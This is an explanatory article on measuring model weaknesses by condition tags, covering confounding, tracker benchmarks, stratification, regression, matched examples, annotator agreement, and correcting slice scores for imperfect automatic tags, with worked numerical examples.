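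Kostić and colleagues scored the same answers in three ways on SQuAD, a test in which the model finds an answer in a passage. After synonym changes, GPT-5-mini lost 4.0 points when the answer had to match exactly, 3.5 when a partial overlap of words earned some credit, and 1.6 when the scoring compared meanings. More than half of the apparent drop therefore depended on the choice of scoring method. We can't attribute the whole difference to bad scoring, because a measure that gives partial credit for nearly everything will also shrink real losses.

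Their rankings also changed less than Brittlebench's. On MMLU, about 1% of model pairs changed order after the synonym changes, and fewer did after the sentence changes. The 23 models scored between 13% and 86% on the original questions, so most were too far apart to swap places. On SQuAD and on AMEGA, a test of clinical advice, between 3% and 7% of pairs changed order.

Number problems are a useful test because there are few ways to write a correct number. Golsefid made 4,473 variations of 100 school mathematics problems and accepted any answer within 0.1% of the right one. The stronger models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, performed well despite typos, new layouts and rewording. The standard was lenient, though. A model "collapses" only when its accuracy falls below 80% of its starting point, so a drop from 95% to 77% would pass.

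*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a much larger effect on similar problems. Even when GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, typos lowered its accuracy from 90% to 70% on 100 problems. GPT-4o is an old model, but a loss that large on questions with numerical answers is too big to dismiss as a marking problem.

### Newer models

Results for later models are mixed. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random wording changes reduced accuracy by 6.9% for GPT-5-nano and 22.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, relative to their original scores. The same Gemini model was robust in Golsefid's study. The two studies used different changes and questions, so a claim that Gemini 2.5 Flash is robust to rewording means little without the details of the test.

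Omar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from 2026, but measured how much the responses changed instead of whether they were correct. They compared each model's response to an original prompt with its responses to the altered versions, and scored the change from 0 (none) to 1. They used 16 prompts from each of six datasets, mostly factual questions:

| Model | Change in wording | Change in meaning |
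|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.12 |

The two columns use different automatic measures of similarity, so their values aren't strictly comparable. But the models rank differently in each. GPT-5.4 changed its wording more than Gemini did, while the meaning of its responses changed the least of any model.

Some of this variation is harmless or even desirable. A person would probably answer a blunt one-line question and a long polite one differently, and both answers can be right. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in wording may be only a harmless paraphrase. Someone would have to mark these responses against the correct answers to find out whether GPT-5.4 makes more mistakes when a prompt is rude or badly spaced. Tags for family, subtype, strength and position already exist, so the marks would give an accuracy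 for each condition, though 96 prompts are too few to detect a drop of one or two percentage points.

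## Does a low score under a tag mean that the condition caused the failures?

Suppose a system that recognizes obstacles for cars takes a test of 2,000 images, half from the daytime and half from the night:

| | Highway | City | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 40 wrong of 800 (5%) | 40 wrong of 200 (20%) | 80 wrong of 1,000 (8%) |
| Night | 10 wrong of 200 (5%) | 160 wrong of 800 (20%) | 170 wrong of 1,000 (17%) |

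The error rate is more than twice as high at night as by day, but only because most of the night images show cities. The system is wrong 5% of the time on the highway and 20% of the time in the city, both by day and by night. An engineer who bought better low-light cameras because of the night score would therefore waste money.

This is *confounding*, where one condition's effect is mixed with that of something else that tends to occur with it. The 17% is still a good forecast for cars that do most of their night driving in cities, but it isn't evidence that darkness causes mistakes.

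*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* gives a real example. The US standards institute NIST found that face-recognition systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. But the time between the two photographs also differed between the groups, and NIST's report notes that this may be the actual cause of the higher failure rate.

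### Tagging a whole video or a single frame

Researchers who test video trackers have studied this problem in detail. A tracker receives a box around an object, such as a cyclist, in the first frame and has to draw a box around the same object in every later frame. The usual score is the *overlap*, the area shared by the tracker's box and the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a complete miss.

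The Online Tracking Benchmark, from Wu, Lim and Yang's *Online Object Tracking* (2013), has 50 videos and 11 tags. The tags include occlusion (something covers part or all of the object), background clutter (the surroundings look like the object) and fast motion. Each tag applies to a whole video, and one video often has several. A tracker's occlusion score is its average over the 29 videos with that tag, including the frames in which nothing covers the object.

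Wu and colleagues concluded from these 29 videos that two kinds of tracker design handle occlusion well. But the occlusion tag covers more than half of the benchmark, so a tracker that is good in general will also do well on those videos. Among the trackers that led to this conclusion, SCM had the best overall score in the standard test, and Struck was 2.6% behind.

Kristan, Matas and colleagues (2016), in *A novel performance evaluation methodology for single-target trackers*, calculate how much frames without the tagged condition distort a score. In their example, the condition is present in 50 of a video's 150 frames. If someone tags the whole video, the other 100 frames make up two thirds of the score. If they tag each frame separately and wrongly include five extra frames, those five make up only 5/55, or 9%.

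Suppose a tracker's average overlap is 0.3 during occlusion and 0.6 the rest of the time. The whole-video tag gives it an occlusion score of 0.50, while the imperfect per-frame tags give it 0.33, much closer to the true 0.3. Whole-video tags distort the scores for brief conditions most, because those conditions fill the smallest share of the video.

Kristan and colleagues help run the Visual Object Tracking (VOT) challenge, a yearly competition. For the 2014 challenge, they tagged every frame of 25 videos for camera motion, illumination change, motion change, size change and occlusion. Three trackers of similar design seemed to do about equally well under the last three conditions with whole-video tags, but per-frame tags showed clear differences between them.

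VOT also restarted a tracker five frames after it had lost its object completely. Without a restart, a tracker that loses the cyclist early scores zero for the rest of the video, whatever the later frames contain. If a tracker always fails once per video, with equal probability at any point, its average overlap will be half its average before the failure. Restarts raised the average overlap of one weak 2014 tracker from 0.24 to 0.49, and that of a strong one from 0.50 to 0.63.

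Since 2020, the challenge's organisers have started each tracker from several points in the video, about 50 frames apart, instead of using restarts. *The Ninth Visual Object Tracking VOT2021 Challenge Results* (Kristan, Matas and colleagues, 2021) explains that trackers had improved so much that restarts no longer gave a robust analysis. In 2021 the organisers still tagged single frames in the short videos, but only whole videos in the long ones.

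Whole-video tags remain common elsewhere. *SAM 2++* (2025) has 18, and *How Far are Modern Trackers from UAV-Anti-UAV?* (2025), a large benchmark for following drones, has 15. *How Texts Help?* (2024) measures conditions frame by frame but averages the measurements over each video to produce a single tag.

Researchers still draw causal conclusions from these tags. *Rethinking Generic Object Tracking Toward Human-Level Perceptual Intelligence* (2026) reports that its new tracker, which uses 3D geometry, matches or falls slightly behind some rivals on videos tagged "viewpoint change" or "fast motion". It attributes this to geometry helping less when the scene or object moves quickly. That is plausible, but the videos come from LaSOT, a benchmark that tags whole videos rather than individual frames, so the tracker may have fallen behind in frames where nothing was moving fast.

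### The tracker that never reaches the occlusion

In *TracKlinic*, Fan, Yang and colleagues describe a worse problem with whole-video tags. A video tagged "occlusion" might have a cluttered background at first, with something covering the object only later. If tracker B loses the object in the clutter while tracker A keeps it to the end, A scores much better, even though the video never tested how B handles occlusion. B might have handled it better than A.

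Per-frame tags don't fully solve this. If B gets no restart, it scores zero on the occluded frames because of a failure that happened before them. Fan and colleagues therefore built a collection of clips that each contain one main difficulty:

1. They gathered 461 videos with about 776,000 frames from three existing benchmarks.
2. An expert tagged every frame for occlusion, background clutter, illumination variation, motion blur, rotation, and whether the object had left the view. Another expert checked the tags. A program added the seventh tag, for large changes in the object's size or shape.
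3. They counted which factors occurred together and turned the two most common pairs, occlusion with clutter and occlusion with rotation, into separate categories.
4. They cut out clips that begin with at least 10 frames free of all these factors, so that the tracker can settle, and continue with frames that contain only one factor or one of the two pairs. For occlusion and objects that leave the view, they added two clear frames at the end, because a tracker can't sensibly be scored on an object that nobody can see.
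5. They counted a tracker as failing if its overlap in the last frame was below 0.5.

This produced 2,390 clips with 280,000 frames, and at least 30 clips for each of the nine categories.

Fan and colleagues tested ten trackers, including leading ones from 2019, so the scores are dated. Only 38 clips showed an object leaving the view, but the trackers usually failed on them, with failure rates from 65.8% for the best tracker to 89.5% for the worst. The runner-up failed on 71.1%, just two clips more than the best. The trackers rarely failed on clips with illumination variation, with failure rates of 8.5% or less. They handled occlusion alone surprisingly well, but did worse when it was combined with clutter or rotation.

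Changes in size or shape accounted for 36% to 50% of each tracker's failures, more than any other factor. Some of these failures probably come from the scoring. If an object grows to more than four times its original area, a tracker with a box of fixed size can't get an overlap above 0.25, even if it follows the object perfectly. Kristan and colleagues also object to using an overlap of 0.5 as the threshold for failure, and show examples in which boxes with that overlap still fit the object quite well.

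Although the collection was designed to prevent confounding, the clips for one factor, size and shape, are also longer than the others. Fan and colleagues kept at most 30 clear frames at the start of the other clips, because small errors build up over time, but did not apply this limit to the size and shape clips. They class a failure before the change separately, but a tracker whose box has already drifted slightly still starts the change at a disadvantage.

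Using only clips with a single difficulty also has drawbacks. A cyclist who passes behind a bus at dusk may be blurred, badly lit and partly hidden at the same time, and TracKlinic excludes that moment. In *Tracking Reflected Objects* (2024), a benchmark of objects seen in reflections, 138 videos have an occlusion tag, and most of them have other difficulties as well. Occlusions that occur alone may also be milder than most. TracKlinic's clips average 115 frames, compared with 1,683 for the original videos, so they are of little use for studying errors that build up over several minutes.

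An engineer can therefore use TracKlinic to help decide which weakness to work on, but not to predict how often a tracker will lose cyclists on a real street. Fan and colleagues recommend using it alongside ordinary benchmarks.

### Comparing night with day in the same kind of scene

Statistical methods can separate the effects of different conditions without discarding examples. The simplest is *stratification*, which *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) describes as splitting the data into blocks (or *strata*) of similar examples, estimating the effect in each block, and combining the estimates. In the driving example, the blocks are highway and city, and the difference between night and day is zero in both.

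With two large strata, we can simply read the answer from the table. With 40 combinations of road, weather and traffic, each comparison may rest on a handful of images, and we need a way to pool them. The *Mantel-Haenszel* method does this with *odds*, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. The overall odds of an error are 170/830 at night and 80/920 by day, which gives an odds ratio of 2.4. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio keeps the strata apart:

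pooled odds ratio = sum of (night wrong × day right ÷ images in stratum) ÷ sum of (night right × day wrong ÷ images in stratum)

For the highway, the two terms are 10 × 760/1,000 = 7.6 and 190 × 40/1,000 = 7.6. For the city, they are 160 × 160/1,000 = 25.6 and 640 × 40/1,000 = 25.6. The pooled ratio is 33.2/33.2 = 1, so night makes no difference to the odds of an error once we compare highway examples only with other highway examples, and city examples only with other city examples.

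A pooled ratio of 1 can also hide effects that cancel out. Suppose night raised the error rate from 5% to 10% on the highway and lowered it from 20% to 15% in the city. The pooled ratio would still be exactly 1, so it is worth reporting the result for each stratum when the strata are large enough.

Pfohl and colleagues use reweighting for the same purpose. They reweight the whole test set to match one group's mix, then compare the resulting score with the group's actual score. Cities appear in 80% of the night images, so reweighting the whole test set to that mix gives an error rate of 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. The night slice has the same error rate, so the mix of scenes explains all of its poor score.

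But a difference that reweighting explains can still be the developers' fault. Pfohl and colleagues warn that this kind of comparison can't distinguish a difference that even the best possible model would show from one caused by bad training. The system might be wrong on 20% of city images because cities are hard or because it saw hardly any in training, and the night gap disappears after reweighting in both cases.

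They also advise using knowledge of what causes what to choose which variables to control for. For example, cameras often use longer exposures at night, which blurs moving objects. If we compared only equally blurred images, we would remove part of the harm that darkness does, and might wrongly conclude that darkness does no harm. Standard stratification uses variables that were settled before the condition of interest could affect them, such as the type of road.

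### Several tags in one equation

*Regression* estimates the effects of several tags at once. For the driving example, it gives:

error rate = 5 + 0 × night + 15 × city + 0 × (night × city)

The result is in percentage points, and each tag is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The last part is an *interaction term*, which measures how much more (or less) harm two conditions do together than the sum of their separate effects.

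Lighting and skin tone interact in this way in face detection. According to *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, poor lighting lowers performance more for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin. An equation without an interaction term would give everyone the same average effect of poor lighting, and a test run only in good light would miss the difference.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. In Zhao and colleagues' photographs, an unusual pose and unusual surroundings together lowered ResNet-50's score by 6.6 points more than the sum of their separate losses, a difference of 37%. Regression on right and wrong answers usually uses log-odds, ln(x) − ln(1 − x), which effective robustness also uses. On that scale, the combined loss is only 14% larger than the sum. Anyone who reports that two conditions "amplify each other" should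 therefore state which scale they used.

Regression can handle more tags than stratification with the same number of images, but only by making assumptions. If the test set had no highway images taken at night, stratification could not estimate the effect of darkness on the highway. A regression without an interaction term would still produce an estimate, because it assumes that darkness has the same effect on the highway as in the city.

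### Filming the same scene twice

A closer comparison uses *matched examples*, which differ in the condition but share as much else as possible. For example, videos from head-worn cameras differ from standard benchmarks in viewpoint, but they also tend to show different things, such as hands that pick up, move and hide objects. Earlier studies had found that trackers do much worse on these first-person videos and attributed this to the viewpoint. Dunnhofer, Manigrasso and Micheloni used matched examples to test this common explanation.

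Dunnhofer, Manigrasso and Micheloni (2025), in *Is Tracking really more challenging in First Person Egocentric Vision?*, therefore took 544 pairs of synchronised videos that show the same activity and the same object, one from the wearer's viewpoint and one from a camera elsewhere in the room. These are the average overlaps of a tracker called OSTrack, as percentages:

| Videos | Average overlap |
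|---|---|
| LaSOT, a standard benchmark | 71.1 |
| Human activities, third person | 49.2 |
| The same activities, first person | 43.7 |

The naive comparison between LaSOT and first-person video shows a drop of 27.4 points, but the two viewpoints differ by only 5.5 points in the matched videos. The other 21.9 points come from other differences between LaSOT and videos of people handling objects. These may include the frame rate, since the matched videos have only five frames per second and objects can move far between frames.

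The viewpoint still matters, since every general-purpose tracker did worse in first person, by more than 9 points on average. But when Dunnhofer and colleagues cut the videos into short stretches in which the object stayed visible, the differences mostly shrank, and trackers based on SAM 2, a large pretrained model, did slightly better in first person. Much of the drop therefore comes from objects that disappear and have to be found again.

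The choice of training videos can even reverse the gap between first-person and third-person scores. A tracker called STARK scored 36.8 in first person and 48.0 in third person after training on third-person videos, but 49.8 and 38.4 after training on first-person ones. A tracker therefore does badly on first-person video partly because its developers trained it on a different kind of video.

The "viewpoint" tag also combines several conditions. A head-mounted camera moves constantly, usually has a wider lens that distorts objects near the edges, and produces more motion blur. Matching the scene rules out differences in the activity, but we still can't tell which of these conditions lowered the score.

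### When the real cause has no tag

Stratification, reweighting and regression can only adjust for recorded variables. If nobody had tagged the driving images as highway or city, the 9-point gap between day and night would have looked like an effect of darkness, and none of these methods could have corrected it. More images wouldn't have helped either, since they would only have made the estimate of the misleading gap more precise.

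We can still work out how strong an untagged cause would have to be. If its effect is the same in both slices, the false gap it creates is:

false gap = its effect on the error rate × the difference in how common it is

Cities raise the error rate by 15 points and are 60 percentage points more common in the night images, so they account for 15 × 0.6 = 9 points of the night gap. If a gap of 6 points remained after we compared like with like, rain could explain it by raising the error rate by 20 points and being 30 percentage points more common at night. But if weather records showed that rain was only 5 percentage points more common at night, it would have to raise the error rate by 120 points, which is impossible. A rough figure for the whole test set can therefore rule out a suspected cause without anyone having to tag every image.

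Cutting pure clips, like the calculations, can't rule out the influence of untagged factors. Fan and colleagues admit that some clips may contain factors they didn't identify, but call the effect statistically negligible. There is good reason to doubt this, because TracKlinic lacks the Online Tracking Benchmark's tags for fast motion and low resolution, so a "pure" occlusion clip could show a tiny, fast-moving object.

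Matched examples better isolate the effect of a condition because they hold constant some things that nobody has tagged. For example, a fixed camera's photographs of the same junction by day and by night show the same buildings, road markings and trees. But the traffic may still differ, and the road may be wetter at night.

Paired comparisons give the strongest evidence that a condition caused the failures, because they compare each image with an altered copy of itself, provided that the alteration is realistic. Rendered images that vary a single factor have the same advantage, and *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2017) applies the idea to tracking by moving a virtual camera inside 360-degree videos. For the driving system, engineers could darken the 1,000 daytime images and score them again. If the error rates stayed at 5% on the highway and 20% in the city, the engineers would have a good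 reason to leave the cameras unchanged and collect more city images for training.

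## How often are the tags wrong, and can the scores be corrected?

In BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images from the University of California, Berkeley, an image tagged "rainy" doesn't always show falling rain. *Focusing on Discrimination Between Road Conditions and Weather in Driving Video Analysis* (Zhang, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2021) shows two images with this tag, one of a downpour and the other of a wet road under a clear sky. An engineer who looks up a driving system's score in rain probably doesn't expect it to include images like the second.

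Falling rain hides things from a camera, while a wet road mostly adds reflections. The "rainy" slice can include both, so an engineer can't tell from a low score which problem to work on. Zhang and colleagues found no written criteria for the weather tags and think the annotators used their own judgement.

To see how much the definition matters, they collected dashcam footage from 45 vehicles in southern Japan and tagged 652 images in two ways. One set of tags came from the hourly reports of a weather station within 1 km. They made the other set by hand, looking at the road first. They tagged an image "rainy" if the road was wet and "snowy" if there was snow on the ground, whatever the sky looked like. A network trained on station tags matched 99.1% of the station tags for these images but only 54.1% of the hand-made tags. Because the network matched nearly all the station tags, the two sets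 must agree on only 53% to 55% of the images.

The two sets of tags differ on clouds as well as roads. The station tags label 195 images as clear, while the hand-made tags label 321. Zhang and colleagues examined the mismatched images and attributed the differences mostly to errors in the weather station's reports. Recording a condition automatically avoids human judgement, but an hourly report from a nearby station can still be wrong about the conditions in an image.

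### Splitting "rainy" into several tags

The obvious remedy is to give each meaning its own tag. *Context Information for Corner Case Detection in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Susetzky and colleagues, University of Kassel, 2023) does this for BDD100K. The resulting dataset, *Additional Context Annotation for the BDD100K Dataset*, covers about 80,000 images and has 11 attributes. Three describe the sky, precipitation and road, and four describe the light (time of day, illumination, exposure and reflections). The other four record the surroundings, tunnels, construction sites and whether the windshield is clear. The dataset comes with a written guideline for annotators.

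Sky, precipitation and road are now tagged separately, so an evaluator can compare wet roads with dry ones when it isn't raining. The windshield tag helps too, because dirt on the glass can blur an image in any weather. But more attributes produce more combinations, and Heidecker and colleagues note that some rare ones have few images or none.

In *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection*, Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026) divide weather even more finely, into 12 attributes that include road spray and water on the windshield. Their dataset has 503,875 images from 227 videos. Three people tagged each image, and the researchers kept the majority answer. If all three gave different answers, the researchers marked the tag "unknown" or left it out.

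Majority voting reduces the effect of individual mistakes on the tags, but leaving out disputed cases can make a slice too easy. If three people can't agree on how bad the visibility is in an image, a driving system may well struggle with it too.

### How agreement between taggers is measured

The usual way to check a definition is to have two people tag the same images separately and count how often they agree. For rare conditions, this *raw agreement* can be high even when the two people often disagree about which images show the condition. Suppose two people tag 1,000 images and each tags 50 of them as foggy, but only 20 of those are the same images. Each person tagged 30 images that the other did not, so they disagree on 60 images and their raw agreement is 94%.

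Most of that comes from images that obviously contain no fog. Two people who each handed out 50 fog tags at random would already agree on about 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of the images. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the taggers got beyond chance:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.94 − 0.905)/0.095 = 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *Fleiss' kappa* does the same for more than two taggers, and *Krippendorff's alpha* also allows for images that some taggers skipped.

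Kappa falls when one answer is much more common than the others. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) had five annotators tag thousands of the same people and vehicles, and makes this point about tags such as age, where raw agreement was good but the answers were very unbalanced. For measuring robustness, the low kappa is a better guide than the raw agreement, because 30 of the 50 images in one person's fog slice would be missing from the other's.

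Published figures for agreement on condition tags vary widely. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), people tagged the contents of AI-generated videos. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91 for settings such as bathrooms and city streets but only 0.23 for rain. The paper suggests that the lower values partly reflect differences in how thorough the taggers were. One tagger may note a light drizzle that another leaves out.

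The same data can also produce very different agreement figures, depending on how agreement is counted. For *Nereus* (2026), a collection of underwater images, three marine biology students reviewed 934 attribute tags that an AI model had produced. At least two students agreed on 93% of the tags, all three agreed on 64%, and the average pair agreed on 74%. Reporting only the 93% would make agreement look stronger than it was.

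The review corrected 43 of the 934 tags, and *Nereus* reports the resulting 4.6% as the AI model's error rate. The students disagreed with one another much more often than that, so the 4.6% doesn't measure how often a careful person would have chosen a different tag.

### How accurate are automatic taggers?

Many projects now use vision-language models as taggers instead of people. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, published a useful test of this in October 2026. They took 800 frames from a northern European driving dataset with existing weather tags, 100 for each combination of four weather conditions with day or night. These are the shares that Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights, got right:

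| Weather | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

"Fog" counted as correct for both light and dense fog, but the model still missed 91 of the 100 frames with light fog at night. Two other small models got only 4% and 5% of those frames right.

Some of the errors on clear frames look like the "rainy" problem again. Qwen3-VL-8B called 53 of the 200 clear frames snowy, and in 47 of those it also reported snow on the road. It may have used "snowy" for snow on the ground, while the dataset's annotators meant falling snow. If we count all 47 as correct, its accuracy on clear frames rises from 48% to 71.5%, but 57 errors remain.

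The table shows the tagger's *recall*, which is the share of images with a condition that it tags correctly. A slice's score also depends on *tag precision*, the share of images with a tag that truly show the condition. Precision changes with how common the condition is, even if the tagger stays the same, so a precision figure from one dataset can't safely be applied to another. Among the 200 snowy and 200 clear frames, Qwen3-VL-8B gave a snow tag to 179 snowy ones and 53 clear ones, a precision of 77%. On 100 snowy frames and 900 clear ones, the same error rates would produce about 90 correct snow tags and 239 wrong ones, a precision of 27%.

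A high overall accuracy can hide failures like these, just as it can for the system under test. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) used the same Qwen model to tag driving footage and compared its tags with human tags on 7,450 frames. The two sets of tags agreed on the time of day in 100% of frames, on visibility in 88.7% and on the weather in 83.6%. A program kept the weather and visibility tags consistent within each video, which helped raise agreement on both. The figures are also averages over all the weather in the videos, so they don't contradict the 9% for light fog at night.

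*AnchorReasoning* has an even clearer example in its traffic-light tags, which come from a simple rule about pixel colours. On one set of 5,300 lights, the rule's tags matched people's 98.3% of the time, but the rule found only 42% of the yellow lights. A looser rule found 87% of them, but precision fell from 95% to 6% because it also tagged many red lights as yellow. The researchers kept the strict rule for red and green lights and had people tag the yellow ones, which is sensible when one condition is rare and hard to spot.

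Larger models have had mixed results. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can recognise the conditions in an operational design domain, the written list of conditions under which an automated vehicle is meant to work. The test covers 232 concepts, 12 of them kinds of weather, with ten images each. Recall on the weather images was 77% for Llama 4 Maverick, 72% for GPT-4o, 69% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 32% for Molmo-72B.

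With only 120 weather images, the difference between Llama and GPT-4o is about six images. The models had to make fine distinctions, such as sleet versus hail, but the test was easy in other ways. Ünal and colleagues chose images that clearly showed the concept, and most were taken in daylight, so light fog at night could be much harder for these models too. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

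The prompt mattered more than the choice among the three best models. GPT-4o's recall over all 232 concepts was 40% with a simple prompt that listed them all. It rose to 73% with five prompts that each covered one area and included definitions and reasoning steps. Asking the model to double-check its answers to the simple prompt lowered recall to 36%. Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a car that has to detect when conditions exceed its limits, but good enough for offline work with human supervision.

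The alternative is a smaller tagger trained only for weather, such as the one Ouattara and colleagues built. For the type of weather, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.99 on their own test images and between 0.81 and 0.98 on three outside datasets. The outside results are a better guide to how it would do on new footage, because all of their 227 videos had supplied frames for both training and testing.

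### Correcting the score with tag precision

Wrong tags usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of foggy images and 10% of all others. A tagger sorts the images into "fog" and "not fog", and 60% of its "fog" tags and 95% of its "not fog" tags are right. The "fog" slice then contains 60% foggy images and 40% others, so its observed error rate is a mixture:

0.60 × 40% + 0.40 × 10% = 28%

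The "not fog" slice is also a mixture:

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5%

The true gap of 30 points has shrunk to 16.5. Gannamaneni and colleagues, who used CLIP to tag images, show how to undo this. Let p be the precision of the "fog" tag and q that of the "not fog" tag. Let F and N be the true error rates in fog and elsewhere. Then:

observed error with "fog" tag = pF + (1 − p)N

observed error with "not fog" tag = (1 − q)F + qN

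These are two equations with two unknowns. To remove N, multiply the first by q and the second by (1 − p), then subtract. The left side becomes q × (observed error with "fog" tag) − (1 − p) × (observed error with "not fog" tag). The right side becomes [pq − (1 − p)(1 − q)]F, which simplifies to (p + q − 1)F. Dividing by p + q − 1 gives the correction:

F = [q × observed error with "fog" tag − (1 − p) × observed error with "not fog" tag] ÷ (p + q − 1)

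With the numbers above, this is (0.95 × 28 − 0.40 × 11.5)/0.55 = 22/0.55 = 40%, the true error rate in fog.

If we subtract the second equation from the first, we find that the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the denominator, p + q − 1. Here the observed gap is 0.55 × 30 = 16.5 points. With perfect tags, the factor is 1. When it is 0, fog is equally common in both slices, so the tags carry no information about fog and no formula can recover its effect. When it is close to 0, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result, and Gannamaneni and colleagues discard those slices.

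### When the tagger and the model fail on the same images

The correction assumes that the tested model is wrong equally often on the foggy images that the tagger recognised and on those it missed. It also assumes that, among images without fog, the model is wrong equally often on those tagged correctly and on those tagged as foggy.

It is doubtful that the tagger's errors are independent of the driving system's, because both use the same images. Fog at night could easily cause both to fail. The tags that are hard for models also tend to be hard for people. Mushkani (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?*, had 12 people and seven models describe 100 street scenes in Montreal, and the models generally did better on the attributes that people agreed about. Darkness affects people's labels too. In *SatoyamaCT* (2026), two people labelled the animals in wildlife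 footage, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 on infrared images and 0.72 on the others.

To see what this does to the correction, take 2,000 images with the same precisions and the same true error rates as before. This time, the model does much worse on the fog that the tagger missed:

| | Tagged "fog" | Tagged "not fog" |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy | 30 wrong of 120 (25%) | 54 wrong of 90 (60%) |
| Not foggy | 8 wrong of 80 (10%) | 171 wrong of 1,710 (10%) |
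| Observed | 38 wrong of 200 (19%) | 225 wrong of 1,800 (12.5%) |

The model is still wrong on 84 of the 210 foggy images, or 40%, but the formula gives (0.95 × 19 − 0.40 × 12.5)/0.55 = 24%. This is closer to the true error rate than the observed 19%, but it is still much too low.

The corrected error rate can also be too high. Suppose instead that the tagger mistakes blurry images for foggy ones, and the model is wrong on 40% of those 80 images. If everything else stays the same, including the 10% error rate over all images without fog, the observed error rates are 40% and 10.2%. The formula then gives 62% for foggy images, although the uncorrected 40% was the true rate.

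Gannamaneni and colleagues know about this problem, and their full formula has two extra terms for it. In the first example, only one of them matters:

extra term = (error on missed fog − error on recognised fog) × [pq ÷ (p + q − 1) − recall]

The tagger found 120 of the 210 foggy images, so its recall is 0.571 and the correction term is 35 × (1.036 − 0.571) = 16 points. Adding this to 24% gives the true 40%.

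This correction requires knowing how often the model fails on foggy images that weren't tagged as foggy, and someone has to find those images first. Gannamaneni and colleagues consider this too much work, especially for combinations of tags, and use only the simple formula. They say their experiments show that the two kinds of mistakes are not always independent.

### How much can 60 checked images tell us?

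The formula also needs the precision of each tag. For the driving datasets, Gannamaneni and colleagues drew 60 images at random for each tag and had a person check them. If 36 of 60 "fog" tags are right, the estimated precision is 60%, but the true precision could easily be 12 points higher or lower. In the original fog example, a precision of 48% would give a corrected error of 48%, and 72% would give 35%. Uncertainty about the "not fog" tag matters much less here, since raising its precision from 89% to 99% only lowers the corrected error from 41% to 39%.

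The problem gets much worse when the denominator is small. CLIP's tags for whether a pedestrian in BDD100K was blurry had an estimated precision of 71% for "blurry" and 48% for "not blurry", so the denominator is 0.71 + 0.48 − 1 = 0.19, and the correction multiplies the observed gap by more than 5. With 60 checks per tag, that multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to more than 40, so the corrected figure would be almost meaningless.

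The same two tags had precisions of 63% and 95% on Cityscapes, another driving dataset, so the denominator there is much larger, at 0.58. This is another reason to recheck the tags on every new dataset.

For a pair of conditions, such as fog at night, Gannamaneni and colleagues multiply the precisions of the single tags instead of checking the pair. This assumes that mistakes about fog don't depend on whether it is night. That is hard to believe, because Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's recall for light fog fell from 56% to 9% after dark. If a particular pair matters, it is better to check it directly.

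If the formula returns an impossible error rate, either the precisions are wrong or the two kinds of mistakes are linked. For example, it would have returned 113% if the observed error with a "fog" tag had been 70% instead of 28%. Gannamaneni and colleagues report a corrected error of exactly 100% for one slice of pedestrians in a railway dataset. The model may really have missed every one of them, but I would want a person to look at that slice before anyone acted on the number.

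### Simulations and a test on celebrity photographs

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tested the correction on simulated data with 200,000 rows and nine yes-or-no conditions. They built in weaknesses, added tagging errors to produce good, medium and bad tags, and repeated each setting 100 times. With good tags, the observed and corrected error rates were close to the truth. With medium and bad tags, the observed gaps were much too small, while the corrected gaps were either about right or too large.

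They also ranked the slices formed by one or two conditions to find the weak ones. About 30 of the 162 possible slices were truly weak. When the tags were bad, ranking by observed error rates found only a few of them. Combining the slices found with observed and corrected error rates caught most of them, but with more false alarms.

This shows that the algebra works, but the simulation's conditions favoured the method. The wrong tags were random, so they were unrelated to the tested model's mistakes. For the "bad" tags, at most 40% of the "yes" tags and 60% of the "no" tags were set to be right, so p + q − 1 was almost always negative. Tags like that are informative when reversed, and the formula can use them. A real tagger that can't detect light fog is more likely to produce uninformative tags than consistently reversed ones.

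The test on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, is more realistic. People had already tagged the photographs with attributes such as hats and beards, so Gannamaneni and colleagues could compare CLIP's tags with human ones. The tested model only had to recognise that each picture showed a person, and did so 94.4% of the time. Many of its mistakes were on people in hats, perhaps because it relied on the hat and classed the picture as an object.

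These are the error rates for the seven slices that the method ranked as weakest:

| Slice | Observed | Corrected | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, no glasses | 33% | 54% | 45% |
| Hat, no goatee | 33% | 53% | 46% |
| Hat, not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

The observed error was too low in all seven slices, by 16 points on average. The corrected error was too high in six of them and was off by 10 points on average. For women in hats, the correction raised the estimate from 38% to 61%, much closer to the true error of 69%. For people in hats without beards, the estimate went from 18 points too low to 18 points too high. For people in hats who weren't smiling, the correction made the estimate worse.

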